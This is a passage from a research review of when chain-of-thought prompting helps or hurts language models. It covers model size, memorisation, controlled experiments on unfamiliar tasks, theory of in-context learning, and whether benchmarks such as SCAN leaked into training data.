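A model's average loss from CoT can also look small because its direct scores were already near zero. Mistral-7B has the smallest average loss in the first table, 3.4 points, but it scored below 3% on five of the nine benchmarks when answering directly. On List Functions, CoT cut its score from 28.0% to 9.0%, the largest loss of any model on any of the nine benchmarks.

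### The same small models on familiar tasks

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B got about a third fewer answers right with CoT on the pattern-based benchmarks. On the 25 better-known tasks that Mehrafarin and Konstas used, CoT raised their scores by 23 and 25 points. Those tasks were GSM8K (school maths), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts) and 23 logic and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

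The largest gains were in arithmetic, where CoT raised Llama's score on multi-step calculations from almost 0% to 66% and Qwen's from 2% to 89%. CoT lowered both models' scores only on recommending films and on a task about humorous misspellings of names, by 3 to 10 points. It also lowered Qwen's score on judging causes by one point.

Small size therefore does not make CoT harmful. The small models may have lost accuracy because the pattern-based tasks were unfamiliar, because those tasks required the models to find the rule, or both. The contrast does not separate these causes, because only the pattern-based tasks require finding the rule.

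Mehrafarin and Konstas also looked for signs that these models can solve more questions than their direct answers suggest. They copied internal states from a CoT run into a direct-answering run of the same question, noted which states produced the right answer, and used those to steer the direct run. Average accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, with about 19 tokens per answer. That beats CoT, but the procedure uses the correct answer to choose the states, so the steering may partly leak that answer to the model. Steering with a single direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence that small models encode the answers but fail to output them.

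Studies disagree about how CoT gains change with model size on familiar tasks. In Ariel and colleagues' list of published claims, Wei and colleagues (2022) report that CoT helped only models with around 100 billion weights and hurt most of those below 10 billion. Meincke and colleagues (2025) report that it helps older and smaller models most.

Ariel and colleagues tested whether larger models gain more from chain-of-thought reasoning, using eight series of models, each from one developer in several sizes. On competition mathematics, gains grew with size in seven of the eight series when they simply asked for a direct answer, but in only four when they forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, gains grew with size in six series when they asked and in all eight when they forced. Whether larger models seem to benefit more can therefore depend on how researchers get the direct answer. This is probably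 a small problem for the nine-benchmark comparison, because its demonstrations discouraged unprompted reasoning.

### An unexplained spread on code

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, by Tughanbulut Kurtulush, compares three models on five well-known benchmarks. It caps direct answers at 32 or 64 tokens, which leaves no room for intermediate steps, except on HumanEval, where the cap is 256 tokens. HumanEval consists of 164 Python functions to write. Each table cell gives direct accuracy, CoT accuracy and the gain in points.

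| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 (+68.0) | 13.8 → 73.6 (+59.9) | 39.9 → 93.8 (+53.9) |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 (+67.5) | 4.7 → 63.3 (+58.6) | 31.9 → 87.3 (+55.4) |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 (+4.6) | 68.8 → 71.3 (+2.5) | 82.0 → 84.4 (+2.4) |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 (0.0) | 82.2 → 85.5 (+3.3) | 94.5 → 95.2 (+0.8) |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 (−28.7) | 51.8 → 61.0 (+9.1) | 62.2 → 85.4 (+23.2) |

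On mathematics, the smaller Qwen model gained more from CoT than the larger one because of a ceiling effect. Both reached about 90% on GSM8K with CoT, but the smaller model had started lower.

The results on HumanEval are the opposite, and Kurtulush describes them as a transition that depends on model size, but size explains them poorly. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are almost the same size, yet their gains differ by 38 points. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 12 points higher than the 32B version when writing code directly, the opposite of what one would expect from their sizes. Kurtulush later calls the 7B model's loss genuine but unexplained.

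Scoring errors may be part of the explanation. An earlier draft put Qwen2.5-32B's direct score at 15.9% because the scoring script left end-of-reply markers in the code, which made correct functions crash. The corrected score is 62.2%, but the paper's breakdown of the model's direct scores by problem complexity still averages 15.9%, so not every table was corrected.

The rule for extracting code could also have lowered the CoT scores. The script ran the longest block of Python in a reply, which might be an example or an early attempt instead of the final function. Kurtulush did not report how often that happened. Until someone reads the failed replies, the spread is weak evidence about the effect of model size and only modest evidence that CoT harms small models at programming.

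### Small models trained on grid puzzles

Small models may do badly on unfamiliar puzzles simply because they have had too little practice. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) gave three models that practice using ARC-TGI, a collection of programs that each generate many versions of one ARC-style puzzle. The versions differ in colours, positions and grid sizes but share the same underlying transformation. The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Google's T5Gemma with about 2 billion weights, and a Qwen1.5 model that uses about 2.7 billion of its 14.3 billion weights at a time.

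After training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 54.4% of new puzzles from the same generators, the Qwen1.5 model 32.8% and T5Gemma 21.1%. On the original ARC-AGI evaluation puzzles, their best scores were 3.5%, 2.75% and 2.0%. Nishat and colleagues picked these scores after testing many stages of training, which slightly inflates them. The original puzzles are also harder, so the drop reflects both new rules and greater difficulty.

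They also ran a more controlled test in which only grid size changed. They trained each model on 123 generators using either small grids (up to 15 × 15) or large ones (over 16 × 16), and tested it on both.

| Model | Trained on small, tested on small (%) | Trained on small, tested on large (%) | Trained on large, tested on large (%) | Trained on large, tested on small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 24.3 | 65.0 | 51.4 |
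| Qwen1.5 (2.7B active) | 53.1 | 12.7 | 42.4 | 36.4 |
| T5Gemma | 64.4 | 5.9 | 33.9 | 45.0 |

Every model trained on small grids scored at least 40 points lower on large ones, although the transformations were the same. Some loss is unavoidable, because one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. If a model makes copying errors independently in each cell and solves 68.5% of small grids, it would solve about 22% of grids with four times as many cells, which is close to Qwen3-1.7B's 24.3%. But Qwen3-1.7B solved 65.0% of large grids after training on large ones, so it could handle that length. When trained on small grids, it learned to apply the rules only at the sizes it had practised.

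The models also scored higher when they wrote a Python function instead of the output grid. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 44.3% to 52.3%, the Qwen1.5 model from 33.7% to 59.0%, and T5Gemma from 0.0% to 16.1%. Writing the rule down can help even a very small model if it has trained on similar rules and a computer executes the rule. Giving the two Qwen models descriptions of the grids and the reasoning in words helped little or not at all when they had to write the grid themselves.

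The study shows that a small model's good score on a familiar type of puzzle is a poor predictor of how it will do when the format changes. It includes no large models, so it can't show that they would transfer better.

### Size and memorisation

Small and large models usually differ in more than size. The large model may have been trained on more text, had different post-training, or come out a year later. Mistral Small 3, for example, is much newer than Mistral-7B. Larger models can also memorise more, which matters if the training data included benchmark material.

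In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) measured memorisation in 20 models from six families, with 1 to 32 billion weights and public training data. They gave each model 32 tokens from its training data and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. Within families, the memorisation rate rose with model size, roughly in a straight line on logarithmic scales.

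Larger models in a family also tended to memorise text made of rarer tokens. In most families, code, mathematical expressions and other highly structured text made up the largest share of the memorised text. Benchmark files such as those of List Functions are also structured text, so a large model may be more likely than a small one to remember them if they were in its training data.

However, differences in training data can matter more than size. Chen and colleagues found memorisation rates up to 100 times higher in one model family than in another. The highest rates, nearly 10%, were in StarCoder, a family trained only on code. OLMo 3 had lower memorisation rates than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, probably because its corpus was larger. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-72B therefore mixes the effect of size with that of training data, so comparisons within a family are safer.

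In most experiments that hold the training fixed, larger models memorise more. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), for instance, compares two Llama 3.2 models trained under the same conditions and reports that the one with 3 billion weights memorised more text word for word than the one with 1 billion. But *TRAP* (2026), a study of private information in training data, attributes most of the effect to larger models memorising the same material sooner. In one of its comparisons the larger model appeared to memorise less, but only because it had trained at a tenth of the smaller model's learning rate.

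Capacity matters most when there is more data than a model can memorise. According to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), models of different sizes perform very similarly on a dataset small enough for all of them to memorise, but on larger datasets each model's memorisation levels off near its own capacity.

Leakage from SCAN does not explain the steady loss from CoT in the Llama family. Without that benchmark, CoT still lowers the three models' scores by 5.3, 5.3 and 5.0 points. This check can't detect leakage from the other eight benchmarks.

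School maths shows more directly how memorisation can distort a comparison of model sizes. Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in the problems but keeps the arithmetic structure. Accuracy without CoT fell by 9.5 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 3.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, and rose by 0.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three models still gained at least 59 points from CoT, so memorised answers can't account for the gains, but they may account for much of the difference between sizes. The 7B Qwen model gained 14.1 points more from CoT than the 32B model on the original problems, but only 5.6 points more on the changed ones.

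## Reasoning on tasks outside the training data: controlled experiments and theory

Changing the names and numbers in a maths problem can reveal that a model had memorised part of the original, but not which rules and combinations of steps were in its training data. Outsiders cannot find that out for commercial models, because that data is secret. Some researchers therefore train models on data they generate themselves, so they know exactly what is new at test time.

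### Two operations on rows of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic results in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, which first appeared in 2025. They trained small models from scratch on rows of letters and two operations, F1 and F2. One operation replaces every letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so A B C D becomes N O P Q. The other shifts the letters along the row, and letters that drop off one end reappear at the other. A prompt gives a row and names the operations to apply, usually two. The model writes the row after the first operation, and then the final row.

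The prompt names the operations instead of demonstrating them, so the experiment tests whether a model can execute known rules in writing, not whether it can infer rules from examples.

| What changed | Trained on | Tested on | Whole chain correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F1 then F1 | F1 then F1 | 100 |
| Combination of operations | The other three pairs | F1 then F1 | 0.01 |
| Operation | F2 then F2 | F1 then F1 | 0 |
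| Letters | Certain rows | The same letters in a new order, or unseen letters | 0 |
| Length of the row | 4 letters | 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters | 0 |

The failure on new combinations is the most surprising, because the models knew both operations. When Zhao and colleagues held back F2 followed by F2 and trained on the other three pairs, the model's written reasoning was always right, but its final answer was right only 0.01% of the time. This is probably because the training data allowed a shortcut. Whenever F2 came first in those pairs, F1 came second, so a model could ignore the name of the second operation in those cases without making a mistake in training. With only two operations, holding back any pair creates a similar shortcut.

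A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 and tested on the reverse order gave wrong reasoning but the right answer every time. The two operations produce the same final row in either order, so the model could apply them in the order it was trained on and still get the right answer.

The failure on unseen letters is weaker evidence about reasoning than the failure on new row lengths. A model represents each letter as a list of numbers that training adjusts, and those numbers are still random for a letter that never appeared in training. On new row lengths, models trained on rows of four letters tended to add or drop letters so that their chains matched the length used in training. Models trained on two-step chains also failed on chains of one or three steps.

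Zhao and colleagues changed the format by corrupting the prompts. Accuracy fell most when they inserted meaningless tokens and only slightly when they deleted tokens. Changes to the letters or the names of the operations lowered accuracy, while changes to the rest of the prompt rarely did.

With a little extra training, the model learned the new operations it had failed on. It learned them quickly when examples of them made up about 0.015% of the data. So a small amount of similar material in a commercial model's training data might be enough to make a task familiar.

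### Do larger models fail in the same way?

The standard model in these experiments had about 600,000 weights, while Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion. In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke doubts that results from such a small model apply to one with billions of weights. He also objects that applying named operations in order is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon one that isn't working. Reasoning models regularly do both, often after writing a word such as "wait".

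Zhao and colleagues tested models of different sizes and got results close to those of their standard model, which partly answers the objection about size. But they trained all the models on the same narrow data, so the test can't show what a model with broad pretraining would do. Some failures also seem specific to the models of the time. The paper opens with a model that works out that the United States was founded in a leap year and then concludes that it was a normal year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that two later reasoning models, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the question correctly.

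In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights. Their task has five operations on rows of symbols: reverse, substitute, duplicate, deduplicate and rotate. They trained the model on short chains of operations, with or without the intermediate rows, and tested it on longer ones.

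| Training chains | CoT, 3 steps (%) | CoT, 9 steps (%) | Direct, 3 steps (%) | Direct, 9 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 91.8 | 22.3 | 10.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 steps | 99.3 | 79.3 | 75.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100.0 | 90.4 | 51.0 | 5.7 |

A model trained on three-step chains solved most nine-step problems when it wrote out each step and almost none when it answered directly. With CoT, it could also combine operations in new ways. Liang and colleagues kept each operation in turn out of the longer training chains, so that operation appeared only on its own. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% and 87% with CoT, depending on the operation, and below 10% without it.

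New lengths still hurt accuracy. If the model trained on three-step chains made mistakes at the same rate per step on longer problems, its 99.3% on three steps would imply about 98% on nine, but it scored 79.3%. For the model trained on single steps, the same calculation predicts 77%, but it scored 22.3%. Some later steps may be harder because duplicating makes the rows longer, but the unfamiliar length probably also lowered accuracy on each step, a milder version of what Zhao and colleagues found.

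Accuracy also depended on each written step containing all the information required for the next. When Liang and colleagues removed the remaining operations and the current input from the intermediate text, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

Factors other than pretraining could explain the better result. *Learning Minimal Contexts* reports that small language models trained from scratch on arithmetic also generalised well outside their training data when their training examples included reasoning. The paper's explanation is that reasoning lets a model predict each token from a few relevant earlier tokens instead of the whole prompt. Small models can therefore generalise, so the failures in the letter experiment were probably due more to the narrow training data than to model size.

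### A new rule in every prompt

The letter and symbol experiments name the operations, whereas *CoT-ICL Lab* (Kothapalli, Firooz and Sanjabi, 2025) generates tasks that a model has to learn from demonstrations, as in the pattern-based benchmarks. Its vocabulary has up to 1,024 meaningless tokens, each assigned a list of ten random numbers that the model never sees.

A rule consists of a graph, which specifies the tokens that each new token depends on, and a set of small random neural networks, each of which computes one new token from those tokens. In a simple case with four inputs, the first two inputs determine an intermediate token, the last two determine another, and the two intermediate tokens determine the answer. All demonstrations in a prompt follow the same rule, and the next prompt has a different one.

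A plain demonstration shows only the inputs and the answer, while a CoT demonstration also shows the intermediate tokens, which makes the rule much easier to infer. In the simple case, a model that sees only inputs and answers has to learn one function of four tokens, which has about a trillion possible inputs. If it also sees the intermediate tokens, it has to learn three functions of two tokens, each with about a million possible inputs.

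Accuracy jumped earlier in training when prompts included CoT demonstrations. With a 256-token vocabulary and 30 examples per prompt, a four-layer model's accuracy jumped after about 800,000 training prompts if they contained reasoning. Without reasoning, it hadn't jumped by the end of training. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, the four-layer model needed 40 examples per prompt to benefit from CoT, while deeper models benefited with fewer. Accuracy was highest on the first token of a chain and fell towards the end as mistakes built up.

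These gains are for few-shot CoT, so they show the benefit of seeing the steps in the demonstrations, and the examples in list puzzles and ARC-AGI tasks don't provide those steps.

### Training on too many worked examples

The follow-up study, *To Think or Not to Think* (Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the benchmark setting. It tested how models trained on prompts full of worked examples handle prompts with few or none. The researchers trained models with 4, 8 and 12 layers on 6.4 million prompts of 40 examples each. Marker tokens separated the input, the reasoning and the answer, so at test time the researchers could make a model reason or answer immediately by starting its output with the matching marker.

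The 12-layer model trained only on CoT examples reached an accuracy of about 0.93 when all 39 demonstrations in the test prompt contained reasoning, and about 0.18 when none did. Models trained without any CoT examples scored about zero when forced to reason, because they had never produced an intermediate token.

Kothapalli and colleagues then varied the share of CoT examples from one training prompt to the next. In the mixture that worked best for plain test prompts, some prompts were nearly all CoT and many had almost none, with an average of one CoT example in three. The 12-layer model trained this way scored about 0.78 when it reasoned after 39 plain demonstrations. The plain demonstrations therefore contained enough information to infer the intermediate steps. Training only on CoT examples had not required the model to infer these steps, because the prompts always included them.

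The score of 0.78 was about the same as that of models that trained only on plain examples and answered directly. So when the rule was new and the demonstrations showed no intermediate steps, even the best training mixture gave roughly no gain from CoT. That is much better than CoT's losses on the nine benchmarks, but far short of its gains on Liang and colleagues' task, where the prompt named every operation.

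The models lost most of their ability on inputs longer than those in training. Models trained on inputs of three or four tokens reached a peak accuracy of about 0.38 on five-token inputs, compared with about 0.28 for models trained only on four-token inputs. Forced reasoning was no better than forced answering on these longer inputs.

The study also tests eight ordinary language models from the Qwen2.5 family, including two trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on a second task. Its tokens are random strings of lower-case letters, and each step builds a new string by cutting up two earlier ones and shifting their letters. All eight models scored zero with every mixture of 40 examples, whether they reasoned or not. The answer had to match exactly, and the limit of 1,000 tokens may have been tight for the two reasoning models. But zero in every condition suggests that the models had no skill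 that the examples could help them apply.

After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an accuracy of 0.67, the 1.5-billion model 0.15 and the 0.5-billion model 0.004. The 7-billion model still got about a third of the questions wrong when every demonstration included its intermediate steps. In about 30% of those failures, both intermediate strings were right, so the error was in the last step. About 20% of its correct answers followed at least one wrong intermediate string. Some of those strings probably had no effect on the answer, since the graph doesn't always use every intermediate result.

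### Demonstrations as evidence about known tasks

One explanation for this pattern treats in-context learning as identifying a task rather than learning it. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) develop a version in which pretraining gives a model a fixed repertoire of tasks, each with some prior probability. A task is "supported" if that probability is above zero. Demonstrations then raise the probability of the tasks that fit them and lower the probability of the rest.

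Two of their examples show how much the choice of demonstrations matters. Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit both "country to capital" and "country to largest city", so they don't favour either rule, and the answer for the USA could be Washington or New York. Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul fit only "largest city". Suppose a model starts with a 90% probability for the capital rule and 10% for the largest-city rule, and allows a 2% chance that a demonstration breaks the rule. The Sydney example lowers the probability of the capital rule to about 16%, and the Istanbul example then lowers it to 0.4%.

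In general, Tong and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the error is at most

b · e^(−rN) + ε,

where N is the number of demonstrations, r measures how well a typical demonstration separates the true task from its closest rival, b collects everything that doesn't depend on N, and ε is the gap between the real model and an ideal one that weighs evidence perfectly. Informative demonstrations make r large. In a test on Qwen3-235B, the model had to name a sport associated with a country. Eight ambiguous demonstrations gave an accuracy of 0.20, and eight demonstrations with distinctive national sports gave 0.60.

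The same reasoning applies to unfamiliar notation. When every demonstration used "×" for addition, Qwen3-235B's predictions were unstable at first but stabilized as examples accumulated. When the symbol changed from one demonstration to the next, they remained unstable even after dozens of examples. A new format used consistently thus carries a one-time penalty that enough examples can outweigh.

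If a new task has zero prior probability, no number of demonstrations can raise that probability, so the ideal model can't select the task as a whole. It may still be able to carry out the task through steps that each have nonzero prior probability. For example, a model might have learned both steps of the rule "keep the elements after the first 0, then sort them from largest to smallest" without having seen them combined.

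| Input | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] | [41, 0, 89] | [89, 41, 0] |
| [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] | [22] | [22] |
| [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] | [53, 73] | [73, 53] |
| Test: [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93] | [53, 40, 93] | [93, 53, 40] |

A model that answers directly has to link the first column to the last with a single task it already knows, and none fits. It might fall back on "keep the elements after the first 0" and answer [53, 40, 93]. A model that works step by step has to infer step 1 from the first two columns and step 2 from the last two, which are easier problems. For step 2, the [22] row is no help, and the [73, 53] row also fits "reverse the list". Only the first row rules that out, so the model is more likely to go wrong on the second step than the first.

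The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of a mistake at each step, so a 5% chance on step 1 and a 10% chance on step 2 give at most 15%. Liang and colleagues prove a similar bound for models trained on single steps, with a further penalty for each step whose training data differs from what the task requires. A long chain of slightly unfamiliar steps can therefore fail badly.

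Tong and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on six-digit addition and then asked it for seven-digit sums. One written plan used only operations the model had practised: six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by 10, and combining the results. To add 4,825,317 and 3,160,488, for instance, a solver can add the first six digits of each number to get 798,579, multiply by 10, and add 7 + 8 = 15 to reach 7,985,805. The other plan included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, which the model couldn't do reliably, and with that plan it did worse than when it answered directly.

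The framework assumes that somebody has already divided the task into steps and that the demonstrations show the intermediate results, like the middle column of the table. A benchmark item for a pattern-based task shows only the first and last columns, so the solver also has to discover the steps. The framework doesn't cover how a model would do that.

The line between supported and unsupported tasks is also less sharp in real networks than in the theory. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to learn linear functions from examples, with no written reasoning. Each function corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and they trained only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that limit was below about 120 degrees, the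 models failed on directions outside the training range. With a larger limit, they handled every direction about equally well, including those nearly opposite to the fixed one.

An ideal model that gave zero probability to tasks outside the training range couldn't have done this. Goddard and colleagues conclude that varied training pushes a network from a specialised solution towards a general one. Their finding supports the suspicion that two operations were too few for the letter experiment, since training on a handful of combinations puts little pressure on a model to learn the operations as separate, reusable steps.

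### How many steps are worth taking

According to Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, task variety also determines how long a model can usefully reason. They analyse a simplified attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its prompt. The task is linear regression, in which each example pairs a list of D inputs with an output, and the layer has to estimate the D weights that link them.

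The layer produces an estimate of the weights, appends it to the prompt, reads the examples again and produces a better estimate. Each pass stands for one step of reasoning. Pretraining supplies the update rule, a matrix A that converts the current misfit on the examples into a correction. If e₀ is the initial error in the weights and S summarises the inputs in the L examples, the error after t steps is

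eₜ = (I − (D/L) · A · S)ᵗ e₀.

Every reasoning step multiplies the error by the same matrix. If that matrix shrinks errors in all directions, more reasoning always helps. If it stretches errors in even one direction, the error in that direction grows with each step and eventually dominates. For example, if 99% of the initial squared error lies in directions where each step multiplies the error by 0.6, and 1% lies in a direction where each step multiplies it by 1.2, the total squared error falls for four steps and then grows.

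| Step | Error in the shrinking directions | Error in the growing direction | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.128 | 0.021 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.089 | 0.091 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.185 |

The best place to stop is step 4. This U-shape follows from the equation without assuming that later steps are worse than earlier ones, unlike the U-shape that Jin and colleagues claimed for noisy reasoning.

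Directions grow because pretraining is limited. Takanami and Pehlevan derive the number of pretraining tasks above which the matrix stops stretching any direction. If the pretraining examples contain no noise, their formula simplifies and gives the following thresholds in the limit of very large problems.

| Examples in the prompt, per weight | Pretraining tasks needed, per weight | Error after unlimited reasoning |
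|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | About half of the initial error, or slightly more |
| 2 | 3.5 | Zero |
| 4 | 1.6 | Zero |

When the number of tasks is below the threshold, reasoning helps up to a certain number of steps and then hurts. That number of useful steps doubles each time the gap to the threshold halves. The lowest achievable error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of useful steps, so doubling the steps reduces the error by only about 29%.

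Above the threshold, the outcome depends on the number of examples. With fewer examples than weights, the prompt lacks some of the information needed, and reasoning can't supply it. With more examples than weights, the error falls to zero, and it falls faster with more examples. But without noise, the threshold rises without limit as the number of examples approaches the number of weights, so a model that could safely reason for a long time with few examples may overthink with somewhat more.

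Takanami and Pehlevan checked the analysis on two attention models with all weights trained, one of which used standard attention. Both showed the same broad patterns over 20 steps, although the error fell more gradually with standard attention. In all of this work, the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so overthinking can occur even on familiar kinds of task. A shift to new kinds would presumably make it worse. The "steps" are numerical corrections rather than sentences, so the thresholds themselves shouldn't be applied to language models.

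### New combinations and new steps

The two theories predict that CoT should help with new combinations of steps that a model already knows, if its training was varied enough to teach them as reusable steps. They also predict that CoT can fail when a step or rule is new, because an error in one step can carry over to later steps or grow, and the model may then do worse than if it had answered directly. Liang and colleagues' results fit the first prediction, and the seven-digit additions fit the second.

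The results on the nine benchmarks only partly fit the idea that CoT helps on new combinations of known steps. If that were all that mattered, CoT should have helped on List Functions, whose rules mostly consist of ordinary list operations, and on COGS, which tests new combinations, but it lowered accuracy on both. MiniSCAN's invented words should have made it harder for CoT than SCAN, whose commands use ordinary English. CoT did lower accuracy by about a point more on MiniSCAN, but the suspected leak of SCAN into training data could also explain that.

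Most of the mismatch probably arises because the benchmark examples omit the intermediate steps. In the theory, and in Liang and colleagues' training data, the steps are given. On a pattern-based benchmark the model must first infer them, which was the weaker skill of the models in the 2025 comparison. A model that writes down the wrong rule is in effect following a plan with a bad step, and direct prediction did better than such plans on seven-digit addition. The hidden chess rules that misled reasoning models are a similar case, because at least one of them combined two familiar movements and the game records showed only where each piece started and finished.

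The best evidence for this explanation comes from Kothapalli and colleagues' 12-layer model, which was trained on known data and given a new rule in every prompt. Forcing the model to reason could raise its accuracy to 0.93 when the demonstrations included the intermediate steps, but was at best about equal to direct answering when they didn't. That result can't explain why CoT did worse than direct answering on the benchmarks, but ordinary chat models had no special training in working out missing steps.

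Variety in training may also help explain why the results changed with newer models. The largest Llama model lost much less from CoT than the smallest on the easier benchmarks, perhaps because it had learned more operations well enough to reuse them. In Takanami and Pehlevan's terms, broader training would also have made longer reasoning safe for DeepSeek V3.2, which gained from CoT on ARC-AGI. Earlier exposure to similar puzzles would have the same effect, because the steps would no longer be new to the model.

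## Whether the benchmarks were already in the training data

How to interpret the nine-benchmark results depends partly on what the 16 models had already seen in training, because earlier exposure can make a rule or a step familiar. Zheng and colleagues considered most of the benchmarks relatively out-of-distribution, but said in a footnote that SCAN might be contaminated to some extent. They tested neither claim, though they used the first to explain why small models did so badly.

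Outsiders can't search the training data for the benchmarks because the developers of the 16 models keep it private, even those who publish the weights. A search could also miss a benchmark. Li and Flanigan point out that the same examples can appear in a corpus in a different file format or with differently cleaned text, so a search would settle the question only if it found the benchmark. The remaining evidence comes from dates, public files and details that models write without having been told them.

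### Dates and public files

Eight of the nine benchmarks had come out by the end of 2023, and the ninth, SALT, appeared in February 2025. Most of the 16 models came out in 2024 or early 2025. Li and Flanigan list September 2021 as the end of the training data for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, so that version can't have trained on MiniARC, 1D-ARC or the text version of RAVEN. The newer models could have trained on all three.

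A late publication date doesn't guarantee that a benchmark stayed out of the training data. One dataset in Li and Flanigan's study came out after OpenAI had collected the training data for its GPT-3 series, yet the later models in the series did suspiciously well on it. The dataset's creators had run early experiments on those models, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then trained on the queries from those experiments.

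They also looked at Spider, a set of questions to translate into database queries, which dates from 2018 like SCAN. They counted how often each of their 12 models produced exactly the query in the dataset. Models with more exact matches were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.88, which Li and Flanigan take as strong evidence of contamination. The evidence seems weaker to the extent that a model that is good at writing queries will also match the published ones more often. But it makes it plausible that commercial models were trained on public datasets of this type and age.

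The table gives a verdict for each benchmark. "Shown" means that a developer's statement or a model's output is direct evidence of training on the material. "Likely" means that the material, or something very close to it, was circulating publicly before most of the 16 models finished training. "Unknown" means that there is no good evidence either way.

| Benchmark | Published | What might still be new to a model | Exposure to test items | Exposure to rules or format |
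|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 2018 | Nothing | Likely | Likely |
| ARC-AGI | 2019 | Nothing in the public puzzles | Likely for the 16 models, shown for some later ones | Shown for later models |
| List Functions | 2020 | Little, since most rules are ordinary list operations | Likely | Likely |
| COGS | 2020 | The notation | Likely | Likely |
| MiniSCAN | 2020 | The invented words | Unknown | Unknown |
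| RAVEN | 2019, as text in 2023 | The particular rows of symbols | Unknown | Unknown |
| MiniARC | 2022 | The rules | Unknown | Likely, through ARC-AGI |
| 1D-ARC | 2023 | Some of the rules | Unknown | Likely, through ARC-AGI |
| SALT | 2025 | The sentences and the artificial words | Unlikely | Unknown |

### SCAN

SCAN is the strongest case for contamination among the nine. Its small grammar uses a handful of English words and can produce only 20,910 commands. TensorFlow's *scan*, a page in the dataset catalogue of Google's machine-learning software, lists all of them, 16,728 for training and 4,182 for testing, each with its correct action sequence. The 1,000 items that Zheng and colleagues used are therefore about 5% of a list that anyone can download with the answers. Copies are also available elsewhere, such as Hugging Face's *scan-tasks*.

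Researchers can always write new inputs for a benchmark such as List Functions, but they can't write an unseen SCAN command without changing the grammar.

Researchers have also explained SCAN's grammar many times. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) calls SCAN one of the most popular synthetic datasets for studying whether neural networks can combine known parts in new ways. It lists a version that runs the translation backwards, one that adds a visual scene, one with more basic words and several new ways of splitting the data. Papers like these usually print sample commands with their answers, as Sun and colleagues do with "turn left after jump twice". A model could have learned the rules from such papers without training on the data files.

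The models' scores on SCAN look like scores on a familiar task. With only five to eight demonstrations and no chain-of-thought (CoT), Gemini 1.5 Pro got 93.1% of the commands right, DeepSeek-V3 91.9% and Qwen2.5-72B 88.1%. The average over all 16 models was 62.79% with direct answering and 60.04% with CoT. On MiniSCAN, which has the same kind of structure but uses invented words, the averages were 20.88% with direct answering and 17.18% with CoT.

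We would expect this contrast if the models had learned SCAN's grammar in training, but also if MiniSCAN were simply harder. Any reader of English knows what "jump twice" means, whereas a solver has to work out from the demonstrations that "glaently" means "repeat three times". MiniSCAN's words are also probably harder to copy, since a model has to assemble "bleently" from several tokens. A model may therefore score high on SCAN because it knows English, without having learned SCAN's grammar in training.

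Sun and colleagues replaced some of the words in COGS, one version of SCAN and a set of questions about geography with random strings of similar length, keeping the grammar the same. They then trained several networks on the altered data. The accuracy of two pretrained language models, T5 and BART, dropped drastically, while networks without pretraining did about as well as before. The altered tasks were thus no harder in themselves, and the pretrained models had been relying on what they had learned about the words in pretraining. This doesn't show that SCAN had leaked into their pretraining data, because they would have learned the same words from ordinary English text.

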